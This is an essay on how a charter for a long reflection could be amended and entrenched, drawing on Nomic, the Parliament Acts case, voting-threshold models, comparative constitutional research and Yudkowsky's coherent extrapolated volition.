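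Acceptance also comes too late to settle the dispute in the assembly. If 62 delegates think the ban is gone and 38 think it stands, Suber's theory implies that the answer depends on whom people and officials come to follow. Hart similarly wrote of disputed court rulings that "all that succeeds is success". A country can usually wait to find out, but a long reflection can't if someone launches a fleet of probes during the dispute. The rule of adjudication that the example charter lacks would therefore have to cover amendments too, and require a ruling before anyone acts on one.

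### Nomic

Suber invented the game Nomic to show how self-amendment works in practice, and *Scientific American* published it in 1982. On each turn, a player proposes a rule change and the group votes on it. The game starts with 16 "immutable" rules and 13 ordinary ones, but players can vote unanimously to make an immutable rule ordinary and then change it like any other. Changes to ordinary rules need a unanimous vote at first, but only a simple majority after two rounds, unless players have altered that requirement by then.

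Players of the game Nomic change the rule for changing rules without much trouble. When they disagree about whether a move is legal, one player acts as judge, and the others can overrule the judge only if they all agree. But players can leave whenever they like, and very little depends on the result, so the game is mainly evidence that self-amendment can work among people who want to keep playing.

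Under one of the starting rules, if a move is equally legal and illegal, or if play can't continue, the first player unable to complete a turn wins. Players therefore sometimes try to create a contradiction. If a contradiction in a long reflection's charter suspended the ban on irreversible acts, anyone who wanted to escape the ban would have the same motive. The charter could remove that motive by keeping the ban in force during any dispute about the rules.

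### Fox-hunting and the Parliament Acts

In 2005 British judges had to decide whether a lawmaking procedure could lawfully be used to amend itself. Before 1911 a bill needed the consent of both the House of Commons and the House of Lords, whose members were nearly all hereditary peers. The Parliament Act 1911, which both houses passed, allowed the Commons to enact most bills alone by passing them in three successive sessions over at least two years. In 1949 the Commons used this procedure, without the Lords' consent, to shorten the procedure itself to two sessions over at least one year. The Commons later used the shorter version to pass the Hunting Act 2004, which banned most hunting of wild mammals with dogs.

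Supporters of hunting argued that the 1949 Act was invalid and that the Hunting Act was therefore invalid too. They said a body that gets its powers from a statute can't enlarge those powers unless the statute expressly allows it. This resembles da Silva's argument about the president.

The case reached nine judges in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. In *Jackson and others v. Her Majesty's Attorney General* (2005), all nine found for the government. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, held that the 1911 Act had created a second way of making full Acts of Parliament, to limit the Lords' power to block them, and had not delegated a lesser kind of power to the Commons. The rule about delegated powers therefore didn't apply.

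He then turned to the wording of the 1911 procedure, which covered "any Public Bill" apart from a few exceptions. Bills to amend the 1911 Act weren't among them, and the omission was deliberate. In 1910 the Commons had rejected, by a large majority, a proposal to exclude bills affecting the constitution or the powers of the Lords. In private talks later that year, Liberal leaders were willing to protect the Act that would embody their agreement with the Conservatives, but the talks broke down over Irish Home Rule.

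The judges didn't need to resolve Ross's puzzle, because they treated the case as a question about what the 1911 Parliament had meant. But political acceptance also played a part. Lord Hope thought a court couldn't ignore that all the main parties had come to accept the 1949 timetable. Both Conservative and Labour governments had used this shorter procedure, and the House of Lords Library lists three other Acts passed under it, in 1991, 1999 and 2000.

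The 1911 Act doesn't let the Commons act alone to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years. The judges disagreed about whether the Commons could do so in two steps, using the Act's procedure first to delete that exception and then to extend Parliament's life. Lord Bingham saw nothing in the Act to prevent this. Lord Nicholls and several others thought that a ban on doing something in one step must also cover doing it in two. On Lord Bingham's view, the extension would succeed only if the deletion came first.

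*Jackson* is good evidence that a court can settle a dispute about self-amendment without a theory of it. But the court had advantages that a new charter's court might lack. Both sides already accepted its authority, and it had a detailed record of what the rule's authors had considered and rejected. It also had time, because Parliament could always repeal the Hunting Act.

### Changing the standard for moral arguments

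A long reflection might also change how it judges moral arguments, and here the legal answers are much less helpful. The assembly can lower its threshold from 67 to 60 without concluding that 67 was ever a mistake. But a standard for moral arguments is supposed to identify the good ones regardless of when they were made. If the delegates adopt a better standard, they may have to conclude that their earlier reasoning was bad, including the reasoning that led them to the new standard.

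Suppose the delegates accept a moral argument when its premises seem right to at least 67 of them. Eighty find it obvious that a moral judgement shouldn't count if it depends on where the person making it grew up, so the assembly adopts this as its new standard. Someone then notices that the 20 who disagreed nearly all come from the same region. The judgement behind the new standard depends on where people grew up, so by that standard it doesn't count. If the delegates return to the old standard, the same premise will still seem right to 80 of them, so they will have a reason to adopt the new standard again.

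David Hume described something like this in the eighteenth century, in a passage that Suber quotes. Hume pictured reason as a monarch whose enemy uses rational arguments to show that reason is unreliable, and so obtains a licence signed by reason. The licence has only as much authority as reason does. Hume concluded that the licence weakens both reason and itself until neither has any force.

Acceptance can't repair this as it can in law. If everyone accepts a rule as law, their acceptance does much to make it law, but the general acceptance of slavery in Aristotle's Greece didn't make slavery right. Some philosophers think moral truth is whatever people would accept under ideal conditions, but Carlsmith's doubts about how to choose those conditions apply here too.

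The assembly could require a new standard to pass two tests, the first by the old standard and the second by its own. The birthplace standard would fail the second. In Carlsmith's example, someone is brainwashed into wanting paperclips and is glad of it. That person's new standard would pass the second test but, with luck, fail the first. Requiring both tests is a sensible precaution, though it would also reject some improvements. For example, a student might start to think for herself only because a teacher she trusts told her to. By her new standard that was a poor reason, but she is better off for having changed, and she may find good reasons later. So when a new standard fails its own test, the delegates could adopt it provisionally and give themselves, say, ten years to find an argument for it that is acceptable by that same standard.

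### Two orders of amendment

Even if every change passes the test in force at the time, the result can depend on the order in which the assembly considers the changes. Suppose the assembly admits three kinds of evidence in moral arguments: intuitions about particular cases, general principles, and testimony from those affected. The delegates review each kind in turn and drop it if the other kinds still in use count against it. The intuitions look unreliable when judged by the principles, because they are inconsistent, and the principles look unreliable when judged by the intuitions, because they sometimes lead to monstrous conclusions. Testimony has no bearing on either. The delegates will therefore drop whichever of the two they review first and keep the other.

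If the delegates review their intuitions first, they drop the intuitions and keep their principles, because nothing is left that counts against the principles. If they review the principles first, they drop those and keep the intuitions. The delegates then ask whether to create a trillion digital minds whose lives are barely worth living. The principles favour more total happiness, while the intuitions are strongly against the idea.

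| Order of review | Evidence that remains | Create the minds? |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitions, then principles | Principles and testimony | Yes |
| Principles, then intuitions | Intuitions and testimony | No |
| Both at once | Testimony | No answer, since the minds don't exist yet |

Nobody in this example cheats or makes an error of logic, and each outcome looks right to the delegates who reach it. The assembly can't easily correct the result, because if it has dropped intuitions, it will judge any later proposal to restore them by its principles and reject it.

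The charter could require every review to use the original three kinds of evidence. The delegates would then end up with testimony alone, whatever the order. But every later standard would have to meet the founders' standard, which defeats much of the purpose of letting people improve it.

Separate groups could also work through the changes in different orders, as a version of the convergence test. Ten changes can come in 3,628,800 orders (10!), so the groups could only try a sample. If a tenth of all orders led to a different outcome, a random sample of 30 would include none of those orders about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Each order would need a new group, because people couldn't forget the arguments they had already heard. Agreement among the groups would at least suggest that the outcome didn't depend on the order of the changes.

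### Yudkowsky's initial dynamic

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky expects the first procedure to be wrong and plans for its replacement. He uses "dynamic" to mean a procedure for working out what people would want, and describes coherent extrapolated volition as only an initial dynamic, whose task is to find out what people would want in its place. That might be a better way of predicting their wishes, another kind of AI, a legislature, a constitution, or an orderly shutdown. In a June 2004 message, he wrote that humanity's collective volition "may choose to change its dynamic".

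The programmers therefore don't have to get everything right, but their starting point must be good enough to answer a very hard question about its own successor. Yudkowsky also wants it to avoid irreversible steps. For example, he rejects an initial AI that would serve each person's wishes separately, because no individual's wishes could rewrite the rules for how individuals affect one another. Any mistake in those rules would be permanent. A procedure based on everyone's combined wishes could still switch to the individual version later.

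He applied the same reasoning to compromise. An early version of his plan required broad agreement before the AI did anything specific, and much less agreement to stop it. Two days later he decided that this might make the starting rules (the "initial dynamic") too hard to replace, because people would have to reach a compromise before they could drop the requirement to compromise. He wanted a strong enough majority to be able to rewrite the starting rules completely. This is nearly the opposite of usual constitutional practice, in which the amendment rule is at least as hard to change as anything else. It makes sense if the starting rules are probably bad, but he doesn't specify how strong the majority would have to be.

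The plan still depends on the order of the questions. The AI would first ask which of a person's desires that person would want it to count, and then what the person wants done. It would also start with the wishes of people alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. That is a reasonable place to start, but the chimpanzees would have no say in whether they are included, and a process that included them from the beginning might reach a different decision.

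Yudkowsky accepts that different starting points may lead to different stable endpoints, each the best by its own criterion. The AI could survey them to see whether one clearly stood out. If none did, he would settle for any that was a nice place to live. A LessWrong wiki page, also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, quotes him as preferring that the AI keep acceptable options open rather than choose between them. That is closer to the spirit of a long reflection, but it works only if the AI notices the other endpoints before it has settled into one.

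In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a technical obstacle to keeping an AI's basic purpose fixed while it rewrites itself, a task Yudkowsky had thought in 2004 would be fairly straightforward in theory. The obstacle comes from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which implies that a consistent formal system of the usual strength can't prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that accepted a successor only after proving the successor's reasoning sound could therefore approve weaker reasoners but not one as strong as itself. People don't reason by formal proof, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to an assembly, but it is still a reason not to require delegates to prove a new standard sound before adopting it.

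Yudkowsky doesn't explain how anyone would know that the rewriting was finished. The natural test, whether a procedure would choose itself as its own successor, doesn't settle this because every stable endpoint passes it, including both standards the assembly could reach by reviewing its evidence in a different order. Asking whether an endpoint is a nice place to live doesn't settle it either, because by then people may be judging it by the standard that led them there.

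## How hard should the charter be to amend?

A voting rule can also pass the test of choosing itself, and passing is just as poor a guide to whether the rule is good. In *Choosing How to Choose*, the economists Barberà and Jackson (2004) describe a constitution as two numbers, the s votes needed for ordinary decisions and the S votes needed to change s. They call the constitution *self-stable* if no rival value of s could win S votes against the current one.

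Suppose the example assembly is choosing a threshold for ordinary decisions, such as its budget. Of its delegates, 40 prefer 51 votes, 35 prefer 67 and 25 prefer 90, and each likes a threshold less the further it is from their favourite. If the assembly uses 51 votes for every decision, including changes to the threshold, the 60 delegates who want a higher threshold can replace 51 with 67. If it uses 67 votes for every decision, no change to the threshold can pass, because only 40 delegates want a lower one and only 25 want a higher one.

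If everything requires 90 votes, no amendment passes either. Seventy-five of the 100 delegates would prefer a lower threshold, but they are 15 votes short. So 67 and 90 are both self-stable, even though a majority prefers 67 to any alternative.

The assembly could also use different numbers for s and S. For each ordinary threshold, the table gives the lowest amendment threshold that would keep the assembly from changing it.

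| Votes for ordinary decisions (s) | Most delegates who would back a change | Self-stable if S is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 60 | 61 |
| 67 | 40 | 41 |
| 90 | 75 | 76 |

With S at 67, for example, the assembly would keep making ordinary decisions by 51 votes even though 60 delegates wanted a stricter rule.

### Why people prefer different thresholds

In the model, people choose a threshold before they know what they will be voting on. Each knows only how likely they are to favour a change over the status quo. A voter's favourite threshold is the smallest number for which, if exactly that many people supported a change, the voter would probably be one of them.

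In an example from Barberà and Jackson, six of ten voters support change 99% of the time and the other four support it 1% of the time. If exactly four people support a change, they almost certainly all come from the group of six, so each member of that group has nearly a two-thirds chance of being a supporter. If only three people support it, the chance is just under a half. The six reformers therefore want a threshold of four votes, and the same reasoning leads the four conservatives to want eight. If the same threshold also applies to changing the threshold itself, a simple majority rule won't last, because the six reformers have enough votes to lower it to four. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable.

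How large a majority a voter wants depends on how conservative they are compared with the other voters, not on how conservative the group is as a whole. If all ten were equally conservative, they would all be content with a simple majority, because each would be more likely to be on the larger side however the vote split.

Some groups have no self-stable threshold if the same number governs ordinary decisions and amendments. Barberà and Jackson describe five voters, of whom three want a threshold of two votes, one wants three and one wants four. When the threshold is two, the last two voters can raise it to three. When it is three, the first three can lower it back to two, and this could go on forever. A constitution can prevent this by ruling out thresholds below a majority.

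It can also set S higher than s. Barberà and Jackson prove that a simple majority for ordinary decisions, with unanimity to change that rule, is self-stable in every group, because at least one person will object to raising the threshold and at least one to lowering it. The more familiar pairing of a simple majority with a two-thirds amendment rule is not always self-stable. In a group of eleven reformers and five conservatives, the reformers have the two thirds needed to lower the threshold for ordinary decisions below a majority.

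California had the opposite arrangement, in which changing the rule was easier than meeting it. Until 2000, school bonds needed approval from two thirds of voters, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. Proposition 39 then lowered the threshold to 55%. It passed with 53.4% of the vote, which would have been too little to approve a school bond under either rule. A long reflection's charter could have the same flaw. If ending the reflection took 90 votes but amending the charter took only 67, then 67 delegates could lower the threshold for ending the reflection and then vote to end it.

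### Refusing an improvement because of the next step

Self-stability involves comparing the current rule with one alternative at a time. Delegates who look further ahead will also ask what the assembly would do next under the new rule. In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin show that sufficiently patient people may turn down a change they would welcome in itself, because it would give others the power to make a further change they dislike. In one of their examples, a ruling elite would prefer a constitutional monarchy to an absolute one, but keeps the absolute monarchy because a constitutional one would give the middle class enough power to move on to full democracy.

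The same thing could happen in the assembly. Suppose it has three possible charters:

- Charter A, the current one, bans irreversible acts and needs 67 votes to amend.
- Charter B keeps the ban but needs only 51 votes to amend.
- Charter C has no ban and needs 51 votes to amend.

Fifty-five delegates want to settle the galaxy soon and prefer C to B and B to A. Another 30 want a more flexible charter but fear losing the ban, so they like B best and C least. The other 15 prefer A to B and B to C.

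The delegates can work backwards from the last step. Under Charter B, the 55 would have more than enough votes to delete the ban, so B would soon become C. The 30 who like B best prefer A to C, so they vote against B. B gets 55 votes, 12 short of the 67 it needs, even though 85 delegates think it is better than the charter they have.

Charter A survives here only because B would not last. The 55 could promise to leave the ban alone, and they would be better off keeping that promise under B than staying with A. But once they had B, they would have the votes and a motive to break the promise. The assembly could solve this by lowering the threshold for everything except the ban, which would be a form of entrenchment.

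The result depends on how much the delegates care about the future. Suppose the 30 value each year under A at 5, under B at 7 and under C at 0, and expect B to last T years before C replaces it. If they discount the future at 2% a year, they should accept B if T is more than about 63 years. At 0.1% a year, T would have to be more than about 1,250 years. Participants in a long reflection are likely to care a lot about the distant future, so they may be especially prone to refusing useful reforms.

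The 30 also don't need to be sure that C will follow. With the same values, if B might turn into C immediately or last forever, they should refuse B whenever the chance of C is above 2/7, or about 29%. That is sensible if they can estimate the chance well. If they tend to exaggerate it, they will block many harmless amendments and may never find out that the amendments were harmless.

American politics has an example of this fear. Article V of the US constitution, which contains the amendment rules, requires Congress to call a convention to propose amendments if two thirds of the states ask for one. No such convention has ever met, partly because people of very different political views worry that it would go far beyond its original purpose, as the convention of 1787 did when it replaced the Articles of Confederation.

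### Does a stricter rule mean fewer amendments?

Both models assume that people use the amendment rule whenever they have the votes. Researchers who study real constitutions disagree about whether the written rule matters as much as this assumption implies.

The political scientist George Tsebelis thinks it matters a lot how hard a constitution is to amend. In *Changing the Rules* (2025), a study of 103 democracies, he finds that those with more rigid constitutions amend them less often. He measures rigidity by how many bodies must agree to an amendment, such as a second chamber or the voters in a referendum, and how large a majority each one needs.

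Nearly all very rigid constitutions have low amendment rates, but the rates for flexible ones vary widely. This makes sense, because people may see no need to amend a constitution even when it's easy, whereas strict rules can block changes they want.

*Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length* (Tsebelis 2025), a chapter of the book, also examines why some countries amend their constitutions more often than their rules would predict. Tsebelis calls the gap between the actual and predicted rates "time inconsistency", as though the country had changed its mind about how stable its constitution should be. Across 100 democracies, the gap is larger for longer constitutions. The coefficient on the logarithm of length is 0.391 (standard error 0.153), although the chapter's text gives a slope of 0.34. Length explains only about 8% of the variation in the gap. Among the 33 OECD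 members, mostly rich countries, the coefficient is larger, at 0.541, but not statistically significant.

Tsebelis argues that people keep having to change long constitutions because they tend to be more detailed and restrictive. This suggests keeping detail out of a long reflection's charter. A clause on how delegates may use a particular kind of AI model could be obsolete within a year, and each necessary amendment would give people another chance to bargain over the rest of the charter.

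Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, by contrast, analyse 790 past and present constitutions in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) and find that none of their measures of the formal rules has a statistically significant effect on how often countries amend their constitutions. Some estimates even associate stricter rules with more amendments. A country's "amendment culture", meaning its shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable, predicts the rate better.

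They measure these attitudes indirectly, using the rate at which the country amended its previous constitution. Tsebelis and other critics object that the earlier rate might reflect the earlier amendment rule, especially since countries often keep the same rule when they replace a constitution. In that case, part of what looks like an effect of culture would be an effect of the rule. This is a serious objection, though it doesn't show that culture has no effect.

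The samples differ too. Tsebelis studies only democracies, where governments mostly follow the written procedure. Ginsburg and Melton's larger sample goes back through history and includes states whose rulers could get any amendment they wanted. Including those states would make the formal rules look less important. Tsebelis's evidence is more relevant than theirs if the members of a long reflection obey the charter, but less relevant if the charter is partly for show.

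Other studies suggest that both attitudes and rules need better measures. *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (Tarabar and Young, 2019) examines up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries, using survey-based scores for national culture. It finds that amendment rates are higher in more individualistic societies and in those more focused on the long term, and lower in societies that dislike uncertainty. But the scores originally come from surveys of IBM employees in the 1960s and 1970s, who may not have been typical of their countries.

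*Social Capital Institutional Rules and Constitutional Amendment Rates* points out that different indices of amendment difficulty correlate only weakly. The study looks at the American states and models the proposal and ratification of amendments separately. It finds that trends in social capital, meaning people's trust in one another and their involvement in civic life, affect how much the states reform their constitutions. That finding could also apply to the assembly, since the 30 delegates in the earlier example refuse Charter B because they can't trust the other 55 to leave the ban alone.

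### How long constitutions last

For *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton studied more than 900 national constitutions written since 1789. As Tsebelis notes, the median constitution in their sample lasted 19 years, the same interval at which Jefferson proposed replacing constitutions. They concluded that flexible constitutions tend to last longer, since people who can't amend a constitution may replace it instead.

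They also found that more detailed constitutions tend to last longer, which seems to conflict with Tsebelis's view that length is a defect. Both can be true, because he measures how often people amend a constitution and they measure how long it survives. A detailed constitution may need frequent amendments and still last, perhaps because the groups that bargained over the details want to protect them. Neither finding shows that adding detail to a particular constitution would make it last longer, since stable countries might write different sorts of constitution.

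Their figures show roughly how unusual a long reflection's charter would have to be. If the risk of replacement were the same every year, a median life of 19 years would imply a yearly risk of about 3.6%. A charter would need a yearly risk of about 0.07%, about a fiftieth of that, to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. To have the same chance of lasting 10,000 years, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.007%.

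The risk varies from place to place. At a constant 3.6% a year, a constitution would have only about a 1 in 5,700 chance of lasting as long as the American one, which has been in force since 1789.

### The United States

The American constitution is the obvious example for anyone who thinks a charter can be both rigid and long-lived. An amendment normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and then ratification by three quarters of the states (now 38 of 50), so any 13 states can block it.

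In *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, Albert counts about 12,000 proposed amendments, of which 27 have succeeded, or roughly 0.2%. The success rate isn't very informative, because a member of Congress can easily introduce an amendment that has no hope of passing. The dates are more useful. Albert divides the US Constitution's history into three equal periods and finds fifteen amendments in the first, seven in the second and five in the third. The latest was the long-delayed congressional pay amendment of 1992. The last one that Congress proposed and the states ratified within the same generation lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971.

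Even so, the slowdown is less steady than those totals suggest. Ten of the first fifteen amendments were the Bill of Rights, which the states ratified together in 1791, and three more followed the Civil War. Long gaps are also not new, since no amendment was ratified between 1804 and 1865.

Albert cites several rankings that place the United States at or near the top for difficulty of amendment, but they differ on which countries rank alongside it. Donald Lutz's study of 32 constitutions put it first. Astrid Lorenz, who studied 39, put Belgium first and the United States level with Bolivia. Arend Lijphart placed it in a tie for first with several others, including Germany and Switzerland. Germany has amended its constitution dozens of times since 1949, so an index that rates the two countries as equally rigid evidently leaves something out.

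American history also shows how much the difficulty of amendment can change under the same written rule. In the Progressive Era, early in the twentieth century, the country ratified four amendments in less than ten years. Some observers worried that amending the constitution had become too easy, and members of Congress tried unsuccessfully to make Article V stricter. Ginsburg and Melton's measure of culture can't explain this burst either, because it uses a country's amendment record under its previous constitution, which is as fixed as the rule.

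Albert calls the present situation *constructive unamendability*, meaning that people could lawfully amend the constitution but in practice have no chance of doing so. He mainly blames the combination of high thresholds and deep partisan division. Reverence for the constitution makes people less willing to change it, and the belief that amendment is impossible discourages them from trying.

He also blames the growing number of states. The legal scholar Rosalind Dixon has calculated that, with 50 states instead of 13, the equivalent of the original 75% requirement would be about 62%, or 31 states. Her calculation measures difficulty by the number of states that must agree. That is a reasonable measure of the cost of campaigning, but more states don't always make success less likely. If each state had an independent 80% chance of ratifying, the chance of getting ten out of 13 would be about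 75%, and the chance of getting 38 out of 50 would be about 81%. At 70%, the chances would be 42% and 22%. So more states hurt amendments with fairly broad support and slightly help those with very broad support, at least while the states decide independently. When states divide by party, as they do now, their number matters less than whether 13 of them, enough to block an amendment, are on the same side.

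Meanwhile, the constitution has continued to change without formal amendment. Courts reinterpret it, Congress passes statutes that people come to regard as fundamental, and presidents establish new practices. Albert suggests that the success of these informal changes may make formal amendment harder, because people stop expecting to need it. A rigid charter for a long reflection could last in the same way, with interpreters changing its meaning while its text stays the same.

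### A rule for centuries

National experience is a limited guide to a process that might last ten or a hundred times as long as any constitution in these studies. The research measures how often people amended a constitution and how long it survived, but not whether the amendments were wise. Barberà and Jackson also caution that a self-stable constitution lasts only while the society's views are fairly continuous, and their model has a fixed population. In the earlier example, the rule of 51 votes for ordinary decisions and 67 for amendments survives because only 60 delegates want a higher threshold. Seven more would be enough to change it. Over several centuries, all 100 seats would change hands many times, and some might go to digital minds.

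On the other hand, a long reflection has time to wait for a good amendment. Suppose the assembly considers one good amendment and one bad one every ten years. Each delegate has an independent 70% chance of supporting the good one and a 50% chance of supporting the bad one. If the good one fails, someone proposes it again ten years later.

| Votes needed to amend | Average time until a good amendment passes | Bad amendments in 10,000 years |
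|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10 years | 460 |
| 60 | 10 years | 28 |
| 67 | 13 years | 0.4 |
| 75 | 61 years | Almost none |
| 80 | About 600 years | Almost none |

Moving from 60 votes to 67 delays good amendments by an average of three years and prevents nearly all the bad ones. A country might find 61 years intolerable, but it could be acceptable in a reflection of 10,000 years if a bad amendment might lift the ban on irreversible acts. At 80 votes the delay is ten times longer, with almost no further benefit. That delay could also be dangerous if the good amendment were needed in an emergency.

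The invented probabilities matter less than the assumption that delegates decide independently. If the same 34 delegates always voted no, no amendment would ever get 67 votes. If a bad idea spread through the whole assembly, requiring 75 votes would offer little protection. The American case looks more like the first problem, and it suggests that raising the threshold is a poor substitute for preventing permanent blocs. For instance, a charter could draw its delegates by lot for single terms so that the same 34 people couldn't block amendments for long.

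Regular votes might also keep people in the habit of amending. New York's constitution requires the state to ask voters every 20 years whether to hold a convention to revise it. In 2017 they said no by a large margin. A long reflection could hold a similar vote every generation, with 51 votes needed to open a review and 67 to adopt any resulting change. Delegates who feared what a review might lead to could still vote against one, but they would have to do so publicly and defend their reasons.

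## Which clauses should be entrenched, and does entrenchment hold?

A charter can set different amendment rules for different clauses. The assembly could let 51 delegates change its budget procedure but require far more votes to lift the ban on irreversible acts. Critics of the long reflection see a version of MacAskill's lock-in paradox in entrenching the ban, because a lasting ban and a power strong enough to enforce it could themselves lock in a way of life. Forethought's list for a viatopia faces the same problem, since it includes both open options and structures that nobody can easily overturn.

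A similar conflict exists in democratic theory, where one school treats every political decision as provisional and another holds that ordinary majorities should not be able to change certain rights. Worley (2009), in *Deliberative Constitutionalism*, argues that the two views are compatible as long as people can still change an entrenched right through the more demanding procedure for amending a constitution. He cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought that a right to the democratic process includes every right the process needs, such as free speech and the right to form opposition parties.

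Dahl's idea suggests testing whether a clause in a long reflection's rules protects the delegates' ability to deliberate or presupposes an answer to something they still have to work out. Many clauses do both, so the test doesn't always separate the two kinds.

### When it makes sense to block a repeal

The case for entrenching a clause depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lifting the ban by mistake would do 100 units of harm, because nobody could undo what followed, while keeping it by mistake until the next vote, ten years later, would do 1 unit. Let r be the chance that the delegates who want to lift the ban are right. The expected harm is r × 1 if they are blocked and (1 − r) × 100 if they go ahead, so blocking them is better unless r is above 100/101, or about 99%. For a time limit on speeches, where both mistakes might do equal harm, the cut-off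 is 50%, and there is little reason to entrench the limit.

This argument fails if nobody can ever lift the ban, because a mistaken ban would then last forever and the loss might also be 100. That brings the cut-off back down to 50%. So the best reason for making the ban hard to lift is also a reason to leave some way of lifting it.

A very high threshold can have nearly the same effect as a prohibition. In the previous section's invented model, a good amendment that needed 90 votes would take an average of more than six million years to pass.

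### The candidates

On these numbers, the ban on irreversible acts has the best claim to protection. But it favours people who want a better plan before settling other stars over those who think settling them soon matters more. If the ban lasts long enough, it will decide that dispute permanently, because distant galaxies will have moved out of reach. It could also block a defence against anyone who breaks it. If a group launched probes, the only way to stop them might be to launch faster ones, which nobody could recall either. The charter should therefore include a difficult but lawful way to lift the ban or make an exception to it.

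Clauses protecting free inquiry and dissent come closest to protecting deliberation without prejudging its results. A majority may be wrong without knowing it, and people who notice the error need to be able to argue with the majority, including about the charter itself. Article 4 of Turkey's constitution does the opposite by forbidding anyone even to propose changing the first three articles, which cover subjects such as secularism and the official language.

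The main argument against an absolute right of free inquiry is that some information is dangerous. A recipe for a new pathogen could end the reflection, and a work like the novel in Carlsmith's example could convert its readers whether or not its ideas were true. The charter could entrench the freedom to argue for any conclusion and leave rules about weapon designs to ordinary votes. This would allow restrictions on the recipe but wouldn't solve the problem of the novel, because any power to suppress persuasive ideas could also be used to suppress correct ones.

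Membership and voting rights need some protection, because otherwise 67 delegates could expel the other 33 and then pass anything unanimously. But a founding rule about who belongs is likely to be wrong. People writing a charter in 1789 would probably have entrenched a rule that only men with property could vote. Today's founders would have to decide whether digital minds get votes, and if each one did, anyone who could copy them could create a majority. Who counts morally is one of the main questions for the reflection, and entrenching a list of members would settle it in advance.

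A narrower clause could protect existing members from losing their votes and let a supermajority decide whether to admit new ones. Even that can have serious drawbacks. The US constitution forbids depriving a state of its equal vote in the Senate without the state's consent. In 1790 the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest. By 2020 the ratio was almost 70, but the largest and smallest states still had equal votes.

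A right to leave makes it harder for a majority to mistreat people, and more reasonable to assume that those who stay have consented. The right is compatible with the ban if it covers only moves to another community on Earth. But the ban forbids departing for another star, and entrenching a right to do so would settle whether groups may colonise space as they please. Even the narrower right has problems, because parents who move to a closed community may take children who will never hear the arguments outside it.

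A right to leave can also be empty. The Soviet constitution of 1977 gave each republic the right to secede freely. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, and the following month the Soviet parliament passed a law that required a two-thirds vote in a referendum and a transition of up to five years before a republic could leave.

The termination rule needs protection because people could get round the other clauses by changing it. However, the founders know less than their successors will about when the work is finished, and an unchangeable rule might keep everyone in the permanent reflection that Hanson fears. A high threshold for ending also assumes that stopping too early is worse than stopping too late, which people with different values may dispute. California's school bonds illustrate why changing the rule should take at least as many votes as using it, whatever the threshold.

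The amendment rule matters mainly because the other protections depend on it. Yudkowsky worried about starting rules that nobody could replace, so there is a case for leaving the general 67-vote rule as easy to change as any ordinary clause. The only parts of the amendment rule that need extra protection are the sentences that give it to certain clauses.

All this favours a short list of entrenched clauses. If the founders entrenched ten clauses and had an independent 95% chance of being right about each, they would have about a 40% chance of entrenching at least one mistake. With three clauses, the chance would be about 14%.

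### Thresholds, time limits and unamendable clauses

In *Tiered Constitutional Design*, Dixon and Landau describe two familiar constitutional models. One is short, abstract and rigid, like the US constitution, and the other is long, detailed and flexible, like those of many American states. A tiered constitution combines the two by having different amendment rules for different parts. South Africa's constitution requires the votes of two thirds of the National Assembly for most amendments, but three quarters for changes to its founding values, such as human dignity and universal adult suffrage.

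Founders can also protect a clause for a limited time. The US constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and Article V ruled out any earlier amendment of that clause. South Carolina and Georgia had insisted on this protection as a condition of joining. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. But South Carolina had reopened its trade at the end of 1803, and merchants hurried to bring in some 40,000 captive Africans before the deadline. Time limits let founders postpone a dispute that would otherwise prevent any agreement, but in this case the delay harmed people who had no part in the bargain.

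The most extreme form of entrenchment is a clause that nobody may lawfully amend. In 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, a constitutional amendment that let Hitler's government make laws alone. The Weimar constitution did not limit what a two-thirds majority could amend. Partly in response, Article 79(3) of the 1949 Basic Law bans any amendment that affects human dignity, democracy, the federal system or some other basic principles. Germany's constitutional court can enforce the article, though it has never struck down an amendment.

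The Israeli constitutional scholar Yaniv Roznai counted unamendable clauses in 734 past and present constitutions for his book *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017) and found that such clauses have become much more common.

| Constitutions adopted | Number with an unamendable clause | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1789–1944 | 52 of 306 | 17% |
| 1945–1988 | 78 of 286 | 27% |
| 1989–2013 | 76 of 142 | 54% |

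These clauses mostly protect the form of government. More than 100 constitutions make the republic unamendable, while some Arab monarchies do the same for the crown. In constitutions in force since the Second World War, fewer than 30% of these clauses concern basic rights. The editorial in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (2017) warns that founders may entrench protections for powerful interests or for an ideology. Roznai's figures don't prove that founders usually do this, but they give little support to the idea that founders entrench what open debate needs.

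### Repealing the protection first

A protected clause is only as secure as the clause that protects it. Suppose the example assembly adds a fourth clause to its charter: "Changing clause 1 takes 90 votes." Clause 3 still lets 67 delegates change any other clause, including the new one. They can therefore repeal clause 4 and then delete the ban in clause 1, perhaps on the same day.

Even if clause 4 covers itself, there are other ways round it. The ban applies only while the assembly sits, so 67 members can lift it by voting to end the reflection under clause 2. If ending the reflection also took 90 votes, those 67 could enlarge the assembly and appoint 23 supporters to reach 90.

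| What takes 90 votes | Easiest way to remove the ban | Votes needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Changing clause 1 | Repeal clause 4, then clause 1 | 67 |
| Changing clause 1 or 4 | End the reflection | 67 |
| Ending the reflection, or changing clause 1, 2 or 4 | Add 23 supporters to the assembly | 67 |
| All of these, and changing the membership | Persuade 90 delegates | 90 |

A threshold of 90% instead of 90 votes would make enlargement harder, but the 67 delegates could still reach it by adding 230 supporters (297 of 330).

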